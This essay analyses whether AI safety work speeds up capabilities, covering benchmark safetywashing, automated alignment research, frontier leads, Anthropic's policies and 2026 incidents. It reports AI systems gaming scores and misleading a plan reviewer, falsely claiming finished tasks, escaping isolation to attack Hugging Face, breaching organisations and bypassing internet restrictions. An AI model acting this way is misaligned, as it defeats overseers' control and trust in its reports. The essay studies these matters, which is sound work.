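In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the researcher Michael Nielsen calls practical alignment work in general "extremely accelerationist". He thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive messages, newspapers would still mention AI only on their inside pages. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without such systems, he argues, there would be no nuclear threat, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

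His later essay, *ASI existential risk* (2025), adds a reason to expect little safety in return. Nielsen fears that cheap ways to kill most of humanity may exist, and that a sufficiently capable AI would help people discover them. An AI that does exactly what its user wants would then be dangerous when the user is malicious, and safeguards against such users are easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen wants researchers to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens defences and institutions elsewhere. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similar more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

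Nielsen's argument about the market applies mainly to work that makes a product acceptable to customers and governments. Alignment training is only a small part of safety research, so the argument doesn't cover most of the field. His argument about misuse would matter more, because if misuse cancelled the whole benefit of alignment work, speeding up AI progress by even a few days would be too much. But he explicitly doesn't deny that people could lose control of AI, and if they could, work that prevents this is valuable even though other dangers remain.

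Christiano also objects to slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. Nielsen's test would still help the researcher with the new training method. If her method mostly makes a company's chatbot more polite, she should count the extra sales as one of its main effects.

### When a safety score measures capability

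RLHF is easier to trace into products than most safety work, because members of the alignment team took it there themselves. In other cases, safety progress can be hard to tell from capabilities progress, since the same test may measure both. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured this overlap, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had discussed mostly in theory two years earlier.

They scored 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, put the results on a common scale, and calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of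 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, meant for research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
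| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests have an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the benchmarks in the first four rows are hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues found this problem in about half the safety benchmarks they examined. A developer could train a larger model, report higher scores on these benchmarks and present the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

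The choice of formula can cause the overlap. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, adds a term for the mismatch to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated and each is equally confident in every answer it gives, but one is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. The first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the second appears much better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that leaves out the second term.

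These correlations show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, which would happen even if safety researchers did nothing. They don't show that safety research speeds up AI, so they do more to weaken claims about its benefits than to raise estimates of its harms. The figures are also from 2024, when Llama 3 70B was among the strongest models in the sample, and such correlations can change. Ren and colleagues think two older robustness benchmarks may once have measured something distinct from general performance but had come to track it.

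They do describe one area of safety research that seems to have merged with capabilities work. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully judge. Its researchers tested their methods on hard questions such as those in GPQA, so a method succeeded if it produced more correct answers. By 2024 people increasingly used the term for giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning, which makes them better at mathematics. This shows that the two fields had similar aims, but not that capabilities researchers needed the safety work. Showing that they did would require a capabilities paper that adopted a method from safety research and measured how much worse its system was without it.

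### Which findings needed frontier models

A study can use a strong model as its subject or as a tool. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, did both and included three tests on models of different sizes. Its AI agents looked for training methods that would correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy.

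The subjects of the first test were open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. For each kind of misbehaviour, the team applied a successful method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original and scored both models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to the larger models. In the second test, 12 agents spent a week on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 spent a week on one with 72 billion. They reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour together in both models. Neither test needed a frontier model as its subject, and open models a few months behind the frontier would have been far stronger than the ones the team used.

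The third test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that outsiders couldn't have obtained and that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The researcher was Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities (156 compared with 158). It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's alignment score and a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

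This supports the hope that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, but the test was easier than it looks. The early version had already been trained on some data relevant to alignment. The agent was also trying to improve the same score used to judge the result, which came from Petri, a tool that simulates difficult situations to provoke misbehaviour. In the main experiments, the team had kept Petri as an independent test. An outside group could run a similar experiment on two open models, although it couldn't compare the result with Anthropic's own training.

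Researchers have more reason to study frontier models when they want to know what those models will do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the models' developers in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 per cent of attempts. Researchers can give impossible tasks to a weaker model, but its behaviour may not show how often a stronger one cheats or how well it hides the cheating.

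However, having a frontier model does not guarantee finding its faults. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. Anthropic learned what to test for from the incidents, and therefore from using frontier models rather than from its earlier safety research on them.

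Christiano's experience with debate shows that some methods can't be studied on models that are too small. But he needed larger models than he had in 2018, not the best in the world, and companies soon built them for other reasons. Safety researchers therefore have good reason to work with frontier models when they are inspecting systems people are about to use, or studying methods that fail on all weaker models. The case for using frontier models is weak for most work on known failures, where the evidence from small open models is encouraging. Researchers can also inspect a frontier model without building it themselves, if its developer gives them enough access.

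### The comparison with gain-of-function research

It is riskier to test safety techniques by building models stronger than any that already exist. Hobbhahn and Räuker compare this to gain-of-function research. Like a biologist who makes a virus more contagious, the researcher creates the danger she wants to prevent.

Comparing AI research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous understates the risk from AI in one respect. Hardly anyone outside weapons programmes wants a more dangerous virus, so the laboratory can destroy it when the experiment ends. A more capable model is very valuable, so its developer has a strong incentive to keep it and sell it. But the comparison also overstates the risk that AI research adds, because other companies will probably build the stronger model anyway, whereas the dangerous virus might never have evolved naturally.

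A critic applied the same comparison to much smaller experiments that Christiano wants researchers to run. These would create "in vitro" examples of dangerous failures, such as a model that behaves well for a long time and then exploits its overseer. Christiano replied that many of these experiments carry no risk of a leak, because they can use a weak model and an even weaker overseer. Defeating that overseer doesn't make the model any more able to defeat a strong one.

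Another commenter doubted that such experiments would stay small. Suppose Alice trains an agent that learns to tamper with the source of its rewards, and then finds a way to prevent the tampering. Bob objects that her solution won't work on future systems, which will explore their surroundings and gradually learn how to do things no overseer has thought to forbid. To answer him, someone would have to do capabilities research by building an agent that explores more competently.

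Christiano accepts that some experiments carry real risk, such as training a model on tasks close to a dangerous capability to find out how near the model is to having it. He would weigh the risks against the benefits, and thinks outsiders should have a say in the decision because the people least worried about a risk are the most likely to do the work. This is a sensible rule for such gain-of-function experiments, but most safety research is not of this kind, because it tests existing models or makes weak ones misbehave.

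### AI systems as safety researchers

A newer argument for strong models is that they can do safety research themselves. Anthropic's researchers published several attempts at this in 2026. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with very little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can help alignment researchers as it already helps the people building its successors. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers.

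The August study is the most detailed. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the research literature for them. An agent would propose a method, write it up before seeing any results, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and share the score with the others. Chen and colleagues calculated the score on each benchmark as

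(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The rules barred the agents from using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. An automatic check rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

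For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method improved the score on the unseen benchmark. The team also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten kinds, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents cost about $130 over that time at $4 an hour each, not counting the computing power for training, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours at $150 an hour.

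Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for six human researchers. But the human figure is an average over all six proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the best method in each run. The agents' method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The people also had one attempt each and couldn't see their results, while the agents tried about 150 methods, so luck probably contributed to the best method's result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

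They also found that starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But every run began with a survey of published work, and 98 per cent of the agents' methods on sycophancy built on one published technique. The finding therefore doesn't show that human research has become unnecessary.

The team found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The agents usually revealed this in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

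The check on capabilities rejected methods that made a model worse, but it would not have stopped a method that made the model more capable. Most of the system would also work if somebody replaced the safety benchmarks with programming or mathematics tests, and the team has published the code. Capabilities researchers may have little use for it, since companies already automate their own work, but it shows how easily a tool for safety research could be used to advance capabilities.

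### Why safety may be harder to automate

The first limitation Chen and colleagues list is that the agents succeeded at problems that already had a good test. They also did not check whether the improvements survive further large-scale training on other tasks, and they concede that researchers at the leading companies might have produced better ideas. They worry that studying failures that appear only after days of independent work will require long experiments, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

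*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for this worry. Automation works best when results are easy to measure, and safety is harder to measure than capabilities, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour. A programming test shows at once whether a new model writes better code, but a model that behaves well in a safety test may be safe or may have recognised that it was being tested.

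Bowkis, Irving (who started OpenAI's RLHF work on language models) and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think automated safety research could go badly wrong even if the AI systems doing it have no hidden aims. Someone has to judge what a set of experiments implies about a system that nobody can safely test in the real world, and people are often wrong about such questions. If researchers train AI on human approval, the errors left in its work will tend to be the ones people don't notice. In most sciences later results expose such errors, but in AI safety the result that exposes them may be a catastrophe.

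Combining the results of several safety tests can also give false confidence if the tests share a flaw. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all five about one time in 3,000. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all five share a flaw that lets the model pass, it passes all five about one time in 20. AI researchers that are copies of one model are more likely to share a blind spot than a group of people, so many automated studies may justify much less confidence than they seem to.

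A simple calculation shows how a difference in measurability would affect the pace of research. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose *k* is 10. If AI can take over 90 per cent of capabilities research but only half of safety research, capabilities research goes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast. These shares are invented, but any real difference between them would widen the gap in the same way. The half of safety research left to people would probably include the slow theoretical problems that Soares worries about.

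In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A single figure for all research can't show whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities research. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies measure the two separately. They say the simplest ways are to test AI on both kinds of research and to ask staff on both kinds of team how much it speeds them up.

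Until such figures exist, the usefulness of AI for safety research is only a weak reason to build stronger models sooner, though it is a good reason to use the strongest ones available. A stronger model would help both safety and capabilities research, and in the example it helps capabilities research almost three times as much. A company would have to nearly triple the people and computing power it gives to safety to restore the balance.

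## Whether a lead can be kept and turned into influence

A company is more likely to shift that much of its effort to safety if it can fall behind for a while without serious harm to its position. The control view depends on the assumptions that a safety-minded leader can do this, that it will hold back when doing so is expensive, and that other developers and governments will follow its example. By December 2026, events had tested all three assumptions.

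### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held the top score for about a year. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at just over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

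Seven weeks is very little time for safety work. Suppose again that alignment research goes twice as fast when researchers can study a dangerous system directly. If a leader with a quarter of the world's alignment researchers keeps such a system internal for seven weeks, it gains the equivalent of about 12 days of work by the whole field. If its earlier successes sped up its competitors by two weeks, the plan has already failed, because those two weeks outweigh the 12 days gained.

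The index may understate how long leads last, because a company's lead continues when it replaces its own best model, and because companies have stronger unreleased models. Amodei's estimate is longer but still modest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he thinks the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

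A company that wants to keep strong AI from careless people must also consider open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models without permission. These models trail the best closed ones by about four months on the general index, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for the skills used in cyberattacks.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
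|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, general capabilities, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones, reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

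The four-month figure may be slightly too low. Epoch AI scores the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, about two points below Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier. But the margin of error on each score is larger than two points, so the data aren't precise enough to distinguish four months from five.

A company that refuses someone its best model can therefore keep similar capabilities from them for roughly four to seven months, unless a competitor sells them an equivalent sooner. That may be long enough to repair important software before attackers have the same tools, but it is far too short to solve the 25-year theoretical problems that worry Soares.

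A lead that is short in months can still be large in capability. In January 2026, METR measured the length of tasks AI can complete as doubling every 89 days. At that rate, a developer seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks about five times as long. If AI speeds up AI research further, the same seven months will mean an even larger gap in capability. This supports the control view, but it also makes the leader more tempted to keep going.

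### How advances spread

Developers have caught up with one another in several ways, some of which are hard for a leader to block. Publication is the easiest to block. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the following year and later overtook Google with the same design.

Competitors can also learn that something is possible without learning how to do it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model, although it did not completely catch up with closed models. Open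 models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. The dates don't prove that o1 caused DeepSeek's work, which may have started earlier, but they show that OpenAI gained little time by keeping its method secret.

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Anthropic is the best example. Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, and by spring 2022 they had trained the first version of Claude. This is a problem for the control view, because a safety-minded company attracts people who may resign over safety, and those people know how its models work.

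Competitors can train a model on the answers of a better one. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained a small Meta language model on them. The project cost less than $600. In their own small blind comparison, the researchers preferred the new model, Alpaca, about as often as OpenAI's. Such copying probably transfers style better than knowledge, so the imitator can't do everything the original can.

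Secrecy therefore protects a method much better than it protects a lead. If the researcher with the new training method keeps it inside her company, competitors may never learn it, but they can match the company's models using other methods.

### What Anthropic said and what it released

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic promised to keep most of its capabilities research secret, but didn't promise to stay behind the frontier. The accusation that it broke such a promise is about what its leaders let investors and staff believe, which outsiders can't easily verify.

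The company's releases are much easier to verify. About a year after Anthropic published *Core views*, its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released that model ten days after Amodei called for slower progress.

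A September 2025 essay is titled *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*. Whatever their motives, that description of their conduct is hard to dispute, since several of them helped build GPT-3 and then founded a company that reached the frontier itself. The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's defence of the Race to the Top, in which he concedes that leading accelerates the field. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what the world gained in return.

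The best evidence that Anthropic will give something up is that it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The four-month delay was about two and a half times as long as the median model stays at the top, so the sacrifice was real if his account is accurate.

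### The change to the scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards that the company thinks its models need as they become more capable. The previous version contained the company's pledge to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0, which relies on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

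Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is the control view's usual argument for entering the race, and Anthropic used it to explain why it would stay in it.

In a 2026 essay on restraint, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a developer slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", in which it slows down even though others will overtake it. Anthropic's old pledge could have required it to drop out, while the new policy requires it at most to burn a lead. Because leads last only weeks or months, the new commitment will apply rarely and briefly. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

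A defender could say that nobody expected Anthropic to keep the old pledge under real pressure, and that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one it would break. That may be true, but a defender who says so concedes a lot to critics of the control view, because the argument for having a careful developer in the race depends on it running less risk than its competitors, even when they are close behind.

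### Breaches and pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, also broke into real organisations during badly configured evaluations. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

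Amodei calls Anthropic's incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe. The numbers above support him on severity, since hundreds of cooperating agents are more alarming than a few separate break-ins. But the incidents don't show the wide gap in safety that the control view depends on. Both companies gave models dangerous abilities, tested them without adequate barriers, and learned about the problem after outsiders had been harmed.

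Both companies also paused some work afterwards. OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused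 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's pauses that summer were at least as extensive as Anthropic's. If accidents make both companies stop, accidents and the lawsuits and investigations that may follow probably explain the pauses better than either company's founding values do. Critics of the control view could fairly conclude that an ordinary company would have done much the same.

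Anthropic's decision to delay its next main training run from November to January is better evidence for the control view. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay, although the summer's breaches were still recent. To prevent theft, the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, and it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Better security makes the models safer and makes a lead last longer, so this work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

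Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It adds that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The prospectus described the delay as a business risk, while Amodei's essay, published eleven days after the shares began trading, described it as leadership on safety. The newsletter does believe that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

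The delay's size is harder to judge. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model stays at the top, so Amodei has some reason to call it "very substantial". But he also wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain one year. Anthropic also seems to have sacrificed little commercially so far, since it released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It has since held back the general release of some newer models until it can better detect misuse, which could cost it more if the hold lasts.

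### Whether anyone can check the promises

In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and it started to do so within about five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may remove some information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

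These terms are stronger than those for other outside reviewers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with only METR at the highest. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological safety, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish the results.

The first report under the new arrangement shows how difficult outside checking will be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

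This is a reasonable motive for a company that doesn't want to accelerate the field, and it follows from the control view. But it means the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence it can't see. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached different conclusions. METR did have the right to say that redactions had been made and how much they mattered, so readers at least know how much of the argument is missing.

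Anthropic's 14-day wait has a different weakness, because it exempts safety research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capabilities research. Ren and colleagues' findings on safety benchmarks suggest that this line is easy to draw in the wrong place. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time.

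OpenAI's matching pledge had produced less by October. When METR moved into Anthropic's offices that month, UA.News still described OpenAI's plan as a promise.

### Whether others followed

The clearest case of imitation is the spread of safety frameworks, documents that explain how a company will respond as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023 and says it was the first of its kind. By the Paris AI summit in early 2025, more than 16 frontier developers had committed to following such plans, according to Anthropic's statement on the summit.

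Leading the field can't explain this success, because GPT-4 was still the top model when Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic needed enough standing for others to take its example seriously, but it had that standing without leading. This supports Mowshowitz's argument that Anthropic could set an example from second place. The British and South Korean governments also contributed by collecting the commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Developers who copy Anthropic when it raises its standards may also copy it when it lowers them, as it did in February 2026.

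Anthropic's support for legislation is harder to assess. The Decoder reports that the company backed transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). A company's support may help pass a mild law but not be enough for a stricter one. In 2024 Anthropic told California's governor that the benefits of SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill, probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. To show that a rule is workable, legislators need support from a company it covers, but that company doesn't need to have the best model.

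Amodei would require outside testing and let regulators block dangerous models. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulators in check. Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam also thinks rules only the largest laboratories can afford to influence would let those laboratories shut out competitors. Some of Amodei's proposals make this less likely. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, whereas a company that only wanted convenient rules would have asked for a single weak federal law. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Amodei, strongly agrees with both of his positions.

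The events of September 2026 may be the best evidence of influence. Within days of Amodei's essay of 12 September, Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside auditors.

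Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Altman accepted the least demanding of Amodei's three steps, which was to admit six evaluators. That puts little burden on a large company, whereas an agreed limit on progress could make it lose its position.

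Other events also helped Amodei's essay. According to Outlook India, Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development intensively for weeks, and the company had good reason to after the attack on Hugging Face. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, probably wasn't a response to Amodei either, because his essay links to it. The signatories' opinions carry weight because they work at frontier companies. But they came from several companies, so the letter is better evidence for the value of having worried people inside the industry than for the value of having a safety-minded company in the lead.

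The accord has even more possible causes. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, signed it alongside Meta, whose chief executive had rejected the call for a general slowdown. The White House wanted an agreement, and the companies faced investigations and public anger over the breaches. The accord has no legal force, so companies could sign it without accepting Amodei's argument. But it includes outside evaluation, which he had proposed less than three weeks earlier. Anthropic may therefore have had more influence on the accord's terms than on the companies' decision to sign.

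Nobody who had opposed a slowdown changed their mind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need one, and mentioned that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He thinks each company can decide for itself when to wait. Axios reported that President Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

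Google doesn't seem to have slowed down either. Freedom Bunker, a partisan source, reports that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its training run. OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay a few hours later with its own proposal. UA.News reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. Such limits would apply much later than a wait between models.

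Other companies have copied Anthropic's documents and promised to copy its evaluators, but there is no good evidence that any of them has slowed down because Anthropic did. Anthropic needed to be among the leading companies to have most of this influence, but it didn't need to be first. Its lead may have given Amodei a larger audience for his September essay, because his company had more to lose from a slowdown than most. Nobody knows how differently the other companies would have reacted if the head of the third-best laboratory had written the same essay.

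### What one developer can achieve, and what several can

Carlsmith explains why restraint by one company tends to disappoint. A careful developer can act without anyone's permission, which is a great advantage. But a developer that gives up its lead by slowing down gains only as much time as the lead provides, and if all the developers race to get a lead that they can later give up, each lead will be small. A developer that drops out of the race doesn't remove the danger from the others. It can still devote more of its resources to safety research and share the results with everyone, and it may slightly reduce the pressure on others to race. Carlsmith thinks these benefits are real but often inadequate.

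Restraint by several developers can last much longer. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country, where a government body could examine each company's evidence of safety before the company takes a dangerous step. The regulator would not build AI itself, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without making them, so companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another.

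Rival countries have no neutral authority of this kind, but he doesn't think they are bound to race. In his example, extinction has a probability of 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If the rival is going to race, your country should race too, because winning is safer for everyone and gives it the world order it prefers. If the rival holds back, the decision depends on how your country values a shared world order. Count the order that it would create alone as 1, extinction as 0, and the shared order as *m*. Racing is then worth 0.5, and holding back is worth more if

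0.9 × *m* > 0.5

This is true whenever *m* is above about 0.56. A country that values a shared future at even 60 per cent of an outright victory should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table has the same structure. Carlsmith adds that a government that announces its rival will certainly cheat may cause the rival to do so. He admits that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would race whatever others did.

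Cheating would become easier as time passed. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose that the leading countries stop while a secret project with a fraction *c* of their computing power continues to improve its algorithms at this rate. It catches up after

8 × log₂(1/*c*) months

With a tenth of the computing power, the project needs about 27 months, and with a hundredth it needs about 53. Progress would probably be slower during a real pause, because fewer people would be working on algorithms and they would have fewer chips for experiments. AI researchers could speed it up again, however. Carlsmith therefore expects that a broad coalition could prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. He thinks the first few years would be the most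 valuable for alignment research in any case.

Agreeing on when to start again may be harder. To judge whether a country's next system is safe, an international body would have to see how that country builds it. If some inspectors secretly worked for a rival, the rival would learn the methods and could use them in a hidden project. Anthropic invited in METR, a non-profit, but still removed most of METR's best evidence from a public report. The American and Chinese governments would have much stronger reasons to conceal what they know than Anthropic did.

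Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project could solve the problem of secrecy, as could one country becoming strong enough to impose limits on everyone else, but either would give a few people extraordinary power over the technology. A pause could also allow authoritarian countries to catch up with democracies. A company that uses up its own lead, or drops out of the race, creates much less danger of concentrating power, although racing to get the lead may concentrate it too.

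He concludes that governments should prepare now to restrain AI development and keep weighing the costs as they learn more about the risk. He rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. Even a successful pause would probably end after a few years, and it would achieve little if nobody used the time to learn how to make the next systems safe.
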